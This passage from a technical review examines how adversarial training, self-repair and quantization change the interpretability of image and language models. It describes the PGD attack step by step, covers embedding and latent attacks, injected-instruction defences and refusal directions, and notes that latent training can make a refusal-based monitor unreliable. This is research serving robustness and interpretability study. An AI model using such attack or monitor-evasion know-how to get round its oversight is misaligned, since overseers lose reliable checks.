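| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models ended slightly above their original scores, while the three larger ones recovered only a third to a half of the deficit. The change happens abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

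This is partly because the 410M model has more suppression to release: its suppression heads normally lower the score by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models become too confident of the answer in their middle layers and correct this later, while large models need less correction. But this cannot explain why the 1B and 1.4B models repaired themselves almost entirely through backups.

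Larger models still have backups. When the researchers held the main backup heads of the 12B model at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the damage, harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88. This is a larger increase than the net backup response of 0.14 would suggest, possibly because helpful changes in some heads partly cancel harmful changes in others. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response from attention heads, while in the 12B model it took 34 heads to reach that share.

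Quantization with the better rounding gave a similar trend. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B. In OPT, another family of language models, it rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest. Pruning gave less clear results. When Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads, including many of the most important ones, larger models again repaired less. When they chose the heads at random, average repair was around zero with no clear trend, perhaps because pruning also removed backups.

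If this decline with size is general, ablating single heads should be more informative in large models, because backup components hide less of the effect. But the evidence comes from one task with fixed sentence templates and one training run per model size. The Chinchilla model also restored about 70% of the lost logit in its middle layers, while the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B restored only 32% of its deficit. The two experiments used different tasks, and one ablated whole layers, so the decline with size may not apply to other behaviours.

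Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair seldom hides the most important components, because these matter so much more than the rest. An analyst is more likely to wrongly include or exclude borderline components. If an intervention such as dropout or adversarial training changes how well a model repairs itself, ablation may find circuits of different sizes in the original and altered models even if the same components perform the task in both.

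## Adversarial training in image models: gradients and superposition

Dropout and Gaussian noise disturb a network at random while it trains, whereas *adversarial training* disturbs it in the way that most harms its performance. People usually use adversarial training to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. For example, a change too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly.

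Researchers noticed early on that adversarially trained, or *robust*, image models seemed easier to interpret. At first the evidence was mostly pictures. More recently, researchers have studied whether robust training reduces superposition.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average, where x is an image and y is its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace this with a min-max problem:

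min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε. (This ε is the size of the attack, not the privacy budget.) The inner part finds the most harmful permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that change.

Solving the inner part exactly is impractical for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD):

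1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The developer then updates the weights as usual, using the altered image with its correct label. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the attack starts at 103 and the gradient is positive at each step, three steps would take the pixel to 109, but the projection limits it to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

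For several images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and got very similar final losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better than PGD. Their robust CIFAR-10 classifier got 46% of images right under the strongest attack they tried. They found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

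### Gradients that look meaningful

The gradient that PGD uses is also the basis of a saliency map. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) showed that this gradient lines up with edges and other things people notice in an image much more in robust models than in ordinary ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that an image can be roughly reconstructed from a robust model's activations, and that directly adjusting an image to activate a feature can show what the feature responds to.

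Part of the reason is simple. If ε is small, the worst permitted change raises the loss by about

ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where the sum runs over all the pixel values. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the gradient. A derivative of 0.001 on each of 150,000 pixel values costs as much as a derivative of 1 on 150 of them, so it becomes expensive for the model to rely on faint patterns spread over the whole image. Strong local patterns such as edges give it more useful information for the same penalty.

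More robustness doesn't always give better-looking gradients, though. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares models' gradients with a separate estimate of how each image would have to change to become more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the two became more similar as robustness increased to an intermediate level, then less similar as it increased further. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust models lost accuracy as well as similarity.

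A map can look right to people without being faithful to the model. One that traces the outline of a dog looks convincing even if the model's answer depends mainly on the grass, while an ordinary model's noisy gradient may accurately show that the model responds to patterns people can't see. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) reports smoother explanations for a robust ResNet-18 than for an ordinary one, but relies mainly on visual inspection, which can't show whether a map is faithful. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review sympathetic to robust models, acknowledges that claims about their alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualizations. It calls for extensive experiments with human participants.

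### Why superposition might make a model vulnerable

Elhage and colleagues suggested that overlapping features make a model less robust. Interference between these features stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are present, but an attacker can choose changes to the input whose interference adds up in the same direction.

Suppose a feature has an overlap (dot product) of 0.1 with each of 300 other features, and an attacker can make changes of total size 0.2, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

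| Attack of size 0.2 | Change in the feature's reading |
|---|---|
| Random changes to the 300 other features | typically about 0.02 |
| Change to the feature itself | 0.20 |
| Coordinated changes of about 0.0115 to each of the 300 others | 0.35 |
| Best combination of all 301 | 0.40 |

The third attack changes the reading more than a direct attack does, although the feature itself stays the same. The best attack is √(1 + 300 × 0.1²) = 2 times as strong as the direct one. If features are spread evenly over the available dimensions, the number under the square root equals the number of features per dimension, so vulnerability increases with superposition.

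Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. If the same holds in real networks, robust models should store fewer features, perform worse and perhaps be easier to interpret. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks of 80% of the input's size. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition matters for real adversarial examples, since other theories explain these without it.

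Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to networks that store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, first normally and then on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair they examined most closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

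The amount of superposition only partly determined how vulnerable a network was. Networks that stored features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than the general trend would predict, and robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are harder to attack than others.

### Sparse autoencoders on robust classifiers

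Gorton and Lewis then tested real image classifiers. They used four versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and the other three against attacks of size 1, 3 and 5 respectively. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four main stages, with eight times as many dictionary entries as dimensions, and allowed 8, 16 or 32 entries to be active at once. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately.

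In this fresh analysis, the robust models were easier to analyse by this measure. Gorton and Lewis interpret the result as evidence of less superposition. A model should be harder for an SAE to reconstruct if it has more features in total, more features active at once and more interference between them. Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error.

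But lower SAE reconstruction error has at least one other possible explanation. If a model's activations varied along only eight directions, an SAE with eight active entries could reconstruct them perfectly, even if the model had packed hundreds of overlapping features into those directions. So if adversarial training makes neurons more correlated, the error could fall without any reduction in superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardized each model's activations, which removes differences in scale but not in correlation. Checking how the variance is divided among directions, as Marshall and Kirchner did for dropout, would help separate the two explanations.

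Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE entries were active on ordinary and attacked images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features at once.

| Stage of ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack (FGSM) | Repeated attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

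The jump in the last stage under PGD is consistent with interference accumulating from layer to layer. However, an SAE trained on ordinary images may also activate many entries because an attacked image produces activations unlike any in its training data.

The evidence from real models also covers only one direction, because Gorton and Lewis could change robustness and measure a proxy for superposition but had no way to change superposition and measure robustness. They acknowledge that adversarial examples may have several causes.

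### When robust models use more features

Bereska and colleagues got a different result with their SAE-based count of effective features. They trained networks with PGD at several attack strengths on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify) and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes and the width of the networks. Robust training raised the count in some networks and lowered it in others. If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, the count should have fallen in all of them.

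| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rise, up to double |
| Ten classes | Usually a fall, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, very narrow (8 units) | Fall for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer, wide (512 units) | Rise, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fall, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rise, up to fourfold |

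Bereska and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks (the *abundance* regime), while one with little to spare has to drop some features (*scarcity*). When they narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its normal width, the rise in the late layers disappeared, as this account predicts. The finding also fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that robust networks need extra capacity.

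Some results fit the account less well. With three classes, a weak attack during training often raised the feature count and a stronger one lowered it below the starting level. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, the opposite of what the account predicts. The overall trend for ResNet-18 is based on only four widths. Bereska and colleagues list several such patterns as unexplained.

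Both groups studied ResNet-18, but they seem to disagree about its later layers. One possible reason is that the tasks differ. Gorton and Lewis's models sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, while CIFAR-10 has only ten, so the first case may involve scarcity and the second abundance. Another possible reason is that the measures differ. The effective-feature count can rise without any new features if a model spreads its activity more evenly. If the shares in the first section's four-feature example changed from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the count would rise from 2.56 to 3.79. Applying both measures to the same models would show which explanation is right.

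These results also complicate the usual explanation that robust models look more interpretable because they contain fewer features. If that were the only reason, the advantage should disappear whenever the number of features rises. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training might instead replace obscure shortcut features with ones closer to human concepts, or that the benefit may exist only under scarcity. They could not test this because their measure counts features without assessing whether people can understand them.

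They propose training a single SAE jointly on an ordinary model and its robust counterpart. This could show whether the extra features are variants of the old ones or replacements for them. It would also give some idea of whether labels from the ordinary model still apply to the robust one, which neither group tested.

### Dropping fragile features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asks which features a network loses under adversarial training. The explanation builds on Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust features, which survive small changes to the input, and non-robust features, which predict the right answer on ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to erase or reverse. If adversarial training removes the non-robust features, fewer features remain to share the same neurons, and superposition falls.

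Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 neurons, but decided in advance which features would be fragile. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. At the two highest levels, where each feature was absent from 88% or 90% of inputs, the ordinary network kept all 100.

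The match is exact, but the set-up makes it likely. At 90% sparsity, about three of the strong features are present at a time, each with a strength of nearly 6, so a typical input has a size of about 10. The attack can be a tenth of that, or about 1, which is five times the full strength of a weak feature. An attacker can therefore create or erase weak features at will, so the network gains almost nothing by storing them. Real features probably range more gradually from fragile to robust, and it is unclear which of them a network would still store after adversarial training.

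Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the retained ones did. This is weaker evidence, because a feature counted as dropped only if its direction had shrunk to almost zero length. What remains may be mostly noise, so its angle to the other features means little.

The toy network also cannot show the increase in the number of features that Bereska and colleagues found. Its task is to reproduce a fixed list of 100 features, so it can only keep or drop them, whereas an image classifier can learn new ones. Elimadi proposes testing real models next.

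If the explanation holds for image classifiers, a robust model would have fewer features to catalogue, and the missing ones would often be those that people find hardest to name. But non-robust features help classify ordinary images, so losing them would also help explain why robust training usually lowers accuracy. The robust model would be easier to interpret partly because it has lost useful features. Analyzing it would also reveal little about the ordinary model's fragile features, which matter for explaining that model's mistakes.

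### Ratings by people and machines

Reconstruction error and feature counts do not show whether people understand a model any better. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this directly for single units in nine image models, including an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would score 50%. The study covered at least 84 randomly chosen units per model, with about 30 participants per unit.

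The example images were either real photographs or synthetic pictures, which the researchers made by repeatedly adjusting an image to increase the unit's activation. With synthetic pictures, participants did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. They also did better on the robust model than on every other model except GoogLeNet, a much older network. With real photographs, participants scored about 80% across the models, and most differences were not statistically significant.

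This suggests that adversarial training mainly improved the synthetic pictures rather than the units. The method for making these pictures follows the model's gradients, which in an ordinary model tend to lead to noise-like adversarial patterns. A robust model has fewer such patterns, so the same method produces clearer pictures. This helps analysts who depend on synthetic pictures, but participants still did far better with real photographs, which are available for any model.

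The test was also easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two non-robust models, scores dropped sharply. They did not repeat this harder test on the robust model, so its units might have an advantage that did not show up in the easy version.

Later, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a model of visual similarity, which chose the photograph that better matched the examples. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 for the averages of the earlier models and at 0.80 for single units. The researchers then used it to rate over 70 million units in 835 models, with real photographs as examples. The robust ResNet-50 ranked below the ordinary one, although the averages for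 all 835 models ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91.

Across these models, higher accuracy was associated with lower interpretability (a correlation of about −0.5). As an ordinary ResNet-50 trained, its interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

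Lower accuracy is therefore a serious confounder for any claim that robust models are more interpretable. An ordinary model whose training stopped early might be just as interpretable without being robust to attack. Neither rating experiment includes an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same accuracy as the robust one, and Gorton and Lewis lack such a control for their SAEs.

Both experiments also rated individual units, so they would miss features that have become clearer but do not correspond to a single unit. The automated rater can score any direction in a model's activations, including SAE features. In a first trial on image models, SAE features scored no better overall than the original units, but the trial did not include a robust model. No published study appears to have used people or an automated rater to compare SAE features from a robust image model with those from an ordinary one.

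## Adversarial training in language models: features and circuits

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, but changing a prompt means swapping or adding whole tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁴ ways to add just 20 of them. Adversarial training needs a new attack at every step, so having this many possibilities makes it computationally demanding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one standard search method takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find a single attack.

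### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by attacking the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. These numbers can change gradually, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. Training took 299 times less computation than with a method that searched over text. The altered embeddings need not match real words, so a user couldn't type such an attack, but the trained models also became better at resisting text attacks.

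Embedding-space training does not always bring this benefit. *SecPO* (2026) tests six versions of it as a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text examples.

*Latent adversarial training* perturbs the activations of hidden layers instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) explains that hidden layers represent more abstract features, so training there may be better at removing the circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that finding the worst permitted change to the activations takes about two-thirds of the computation, even with only eight attack steps.

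Latent training therefore acts directly on the activations that probes and SAEs take as input. But most research on it measures safety and usefulness, and the most detailed evidence on features and circuits comes from embedding attacks on a small model.

### A matched pair of models

The image experiments lacked an ordinary model with the same accuracy as the robust one. Elimadi's GPT-2 Small experiment has such a control for one task, name completion. Elimadi first tried training models from scratch, but an ordinary model trained on 9.9 billion tokens got only 55.4% of the names right. The official GPT-2 checkpoint got 99.7%, so Elimadi trained that model further instead.

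In the adversarial versions, a ten-step attack shifted each token's embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length. Training then minimised

(1 − α) · loss on ordinary text + α · loss under attack,

with α set to 0.2 or 0.5. This gave six adversarially trained models and one ordinary control, all still more than 99% accurate on the names.

A model can look robust because the attack used to test it is weak. In an early trial, a model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step one. Elimadi therefore accepted a model only if the two attacks gave losses within 0.10 of each other. Four of the six models passed, and the main comparison uses the most robust of those four. The ten-step attack multiplied its perplexity by about 1.4, compared with 5.2 for the control.

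### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained three SAEs on each model, using the activations entering the eighth of its 12 blocks. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per token. The average squared reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model (1.1293) than for the ordinary one (1.1601). The difference is small, but the two models' errors did not overlap across SAE seeds. The difference grew to about 12% after rescaling all activations to the same length, so it doesn't come from the robust model having smaller activations.

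As with the image classifiers, lower reconstruction error could mean less superposition or activations that vary along fewer directions. Elimadi measured how the variance was divided among directions and found it slightly more concentrated in the robust model. Elimadi reasonably treats this as independent evidence of a simpler representation, but it also supports the explanation that the activations vary along fewer directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the robust model has less superposition.

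The number of features involved in the task fell more clearly. Elimadi counted every SAE feature active on at least one prompt, at a name or at the final position.

| Name-completion task | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 50% of attribution | 48 | 43 |
| Features that account for 80% of attribution | 193 | 163 |
| Features that account for 90% of attribution | 343 | 276 |

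Attribution here estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for the right name. The other two SAE seeds gave similar counts, and the number of active features fell steadily from the least robust model to the most robust.

The robust model had fewer active features to inspect, but the attribution was no more concentrated among them. It took 23% of the active features to account for 90% of the attribution, compared with 21% in the ordinary model. Both SAEs use about 32 features per token on ordinary text, so the smaller total probably means that the robust model reuses the same features across more prompts.

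Elimadi also tested whether the features were more specialised by removing the most important ones one at a time and measuring how much the model's whole output changed. The robust model's output changed less with two SAE seeds and more with the third, so the result is inconclusive. Elimadi did not test whether people could understand the features.

### Circuit size and the faithfulness threshold

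To find circuits, Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs with 32,491 connections, or *edges*. The search used a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on each prompt and on its corrupted version.
2. For each edge, estimate how much the score would change if the edge carried its corrupted value. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient of the score, averaged over several points between the two prompts. A gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important edge.
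3. Keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects, whether positive or negative, and give all the others their corrupted values.
4. Compute the faithfulness of the resulting circuit, F(k), with the formula from the first section.

Elimadi computed F(k) for 16 values of k and recorded the first value that reached each threshold.

| Required faithfulness | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
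|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The underlying values of F(k) show why the order reverses as the threshold rises.

| Edges kept | F, ordinary model | F, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
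| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary model recovers most of the behaviour with slightly fewer edges than the robust model, then barely improves between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. It seems to depend on thousands of weak connections for the last tenth of its score, while the robust model seems to depend on them much less. This would fit the explanation from image models that adversarial training discourages reliance on many faint signals, though nobody has tested it here.

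Some of the gaps depend on how the threshold is set and applied. At 2,000 edges the ordinary model misses the 90% threshold by one percentage point, so lowering the threshold to 89% would reduce the gap from fourfold to twofold. The robust model reaches 97% at 2,000 edges but falls to 92% at 4,000, because some of the added edges work against the right answer. It stays above 95% only from 8,000 edges onwards. If a circuit had to stay above the threshold as edges were added, the eightfold gap at 95% would shrink to twofold.

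The ratio is also uncertain because the tested values of k were widely spaced. The ordinary model first reached 95% between 8,000 and 16,000 edges and the robust one between 1,000 and 2,000, so the true ratio could be from 4 to 16.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges, and *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models represent gender, uses 80%. The two GPT-2 models tie at both thresholds. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, needs no threshold because it measures the area under the whole faithfulness curve.

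But the area depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Elimadi used a logarithmic axis, which gives as much weight to the step from 1 edge to 2 as to the step from 8,000 to 16,000. On that axis the ordinary model has the larger area, 0.87 against 0.60. Mueller and colleagues used the plain proportion of edges, which gives most of the weight to large circuits. With the same values of F(k) on that axis, the robust model has the larger area, about 0.96 against 0.94.

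The right threshold depends on what the analyst needs. For a rough account of the main mechanism, 85% may be enough, and adversarial training made no difference at that level. Someone who wants to rule out other routes to the same behaviour needs a higher threshold, where the robust model has a clear advantage. Its 2,000 edges are about 6% of the graph, compared with about half for the ordinary model's 16,000, but 2,000 is still far too many for a person to trace by hand.

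### Other models, prompts and tasks

All six adversarially trained models showed the advantage at high faithfulness, needing 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. The result was similar in a second pair of models trained on different web text, where the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and the ordinary model needed 4,000. However, Elimadi did not repeat the ordinary training with another seed, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

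Each circuit also came from a single search on the same 200 prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts for this kind of search in three models, including GPT-2 Small. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either. This overlap measures which edges the search selects, not how many it needs, but it makes an edge count from a single search less trustworthy. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples.

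The prompts also mix two word orders, with half naming Mary first and half naming John first. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, including on this task. A circuit for the mixed prompts may therefore combine several smaller ones. The robust model might need fewer edges because it handles both word orders the same way, even if its circuit for each order is no smaller. Searching for a separate circuit for each word order would test this.

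Self-repair could also affect the count, since backup components add edges. Elimadi checked for backups, but only in circuits with 10 to 14 components and faithfulness far below 85%, so it is still unclear whether backups account for the ordinary model's thousands of extra edges.

The year-span task from the first section offers little support. By Elimadi's values, both models reached 85% faithfulness with 128 edges and 90% with 256. The robust model needed fewer edges only at 95% faithfulness, where it used 2,000 compared with the other model's 8,000. It was also much worse at the task, and the other adversarially trained models were worse to a lesser degree. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the models' ability to do this task, which was not apparent from their accuracy on names.

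All of these results come from analyzing each model from scratch. Elimadi did not test whether the ordinary model's SAE or circuit still worked on the robust one. That test would be fairly easy to run and interpret because both models started from the same weights. It is also unknown whether the results hold for larger models or for attacks on hidden layers.

### Refusal after latent adversarial training

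Latent adversarial training usually aims to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. One implementation, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), perturbs the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24, then trains the model to give a harmless answer anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) calls latent training one of the most effective defences but notes that it can make models less useful.

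Refusal is convenient to study because Arditi and colleagues found that it depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how adversarial training changes the way Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, represents refusal. It compares the released model, which had ordinary safety training, with versions further trained against attacks on the embeddings or on the fourth layer.

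For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, the researchers subtracted one activation from the other, then found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

| Training | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding attacks | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent attacks | 54% | 20% | 74% |

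Abbas and colleagues expected latent training to spread refusal over more directions, and conclude that it did the opposite. Two directions do summarise the differences much better after latent training. But most of the change is in the second direction, which became four times as prominent, so the evidence is weak for their further claim that a single direction now describes refusal better. An analyst who still looked at only one direction would miss the second.

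However, when Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations in four layers along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful and harmless requests looked less separate after latent training. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the directions in which activations vary most need not be the ones that distinguish harmful requests. They did not train a probe on each model, which would have shown whether the distinction had actually become harder to read.

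The paired instructions also differed in topic and wording, so the differences between their activations reflect more than refusal. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the directions mean. They tested one model, with one version of each kind of training.

Training without attacks can also change how a model represents refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three language models with three ordinary methods, and each method moved the refusal direction away from the original model's. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) links concentrated refusal in a one-billion-parameter model to training on refusals that all begin in similar ways, and finds that more varied openings can spread it out. Repetitive refusals could therefore have contributed to the concentration in Llama 2. However, the version trained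 on embedding attacks came from the same training framework and showed no such concentration, so the location of the attack probably matters.

Newer forms of latent training might have different effects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods use one perturbation at a time, which tends to produce the same kind of harmful answer. They instead train against several perturbations chosen to change later activations in different ways. They show that this produces more varied answers during training, but they evaluate the trained model's safety and usefulness, not how it represents refusal.

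Some earlier methods that Chen and colleagues describe build the perturbation from the refusal direction. This trains the model to refuse even when its activations move along the direction that analysts use to detect refusal. A monitor based on that direction could become unreliable, so developers would need to retest it after training.

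## Quantization: internal features and explanations

Private training, dropout and adversarial training all act while a model is learning, but *quantization* usually comes afterward. It stores the model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster.

### How rounding works

The simplest method, *round-to-nearest*, moves each weight to the closest value on an evenly spaced grid. With b bits, the grid values are whole-number multiples of a step s, from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. The step is

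s = largest absolute weight / (2^(b−1) − 1),

and a weight w becomes s · round(w/s).

Four bits allow 16 multiples of a fixed step, from −8 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, so a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.30 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the largest weight were 1.40, the step would be 0.20 and 0.31 would become 0.40. Developers therefore usually choose a separate step for each group of weights, such as those that feed one neuron.

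Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step. When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B's weights this way, the average error was about 1.2% of a typical weight at eight bits, 4.9% at six and 21% at four.

More careful methods, such as GPTQ and GPFQ, try to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original, even if single weights end up further from their old values. Suppose two weights of 0.34 always receive the same input. Round-to-nearest turns both into 0.30, so their sum falls from 0.68 to 0.60. A method that corrects the error as it goes rounds the first to 0.30, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.40, for a sum of 0.70. AWQ uses the activations to find the weights that matter most and rescales them so that they lose less precision. NF4, a four-bit format in the bitsandbytes library, spaces its 16 values unevenly to suit the bell-shaped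 distribution of most weights. Two four-bit versions of the same model can therefore differ a lot in how close they are to the original.

### Features under a fixed sparse autoencoder

Duan quantized Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with round-to-nearest and used an existing SAE for one layer of each model. The original and quantized versions of each model processed the same text, and the same SAE encoded the activations of both. For each feature, Duan computed the Pearson correlation across tokens between its activations in the two versions. A feature counted as *surviving* if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

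| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Features degraded gradually as precision decreased. At six bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had degraded, but none had fallen below 0.5. Severe damage became common only at four bits.

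Duan checked the seven-bit result from the first section, in which Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded. The improvement recurred in five random samples of the text and under a second way of measuring perplexity that gives the model more context. By that second measure, even the six-bit model's perplexity was 3.5% better than the original's, though only half its features survived.

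However, Gemma's perplexity was suspiciously poor from the start. It was 459 in the main test, compared with 68 for Pythia-70M, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. More context lowered it to 46, still a high figure. Gemma's shorter text blocks probably don't explain such a large gap with Pythia. If something in the set-up was impairing the model, a small disturbance could have helped it by accident, and the improvement might not recur in a model that is working normally. The broader warning about perplexity does not depend on Gemma's result. Seven-bit rounding raised Pythia's perplexity by only 2.3%, which many developers would accept, yet 13.7% of its features degraded.

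The survival rates also depend on the threshold Duan chose. In six-bit Pythia, 80% of features survive at a threshold of 0.80, 62% at 0.90 and 44% at 0.95. In six-bit Gemma, the median correlation was 0.903, so a slightly higher threshold would have classed most features as degraded.

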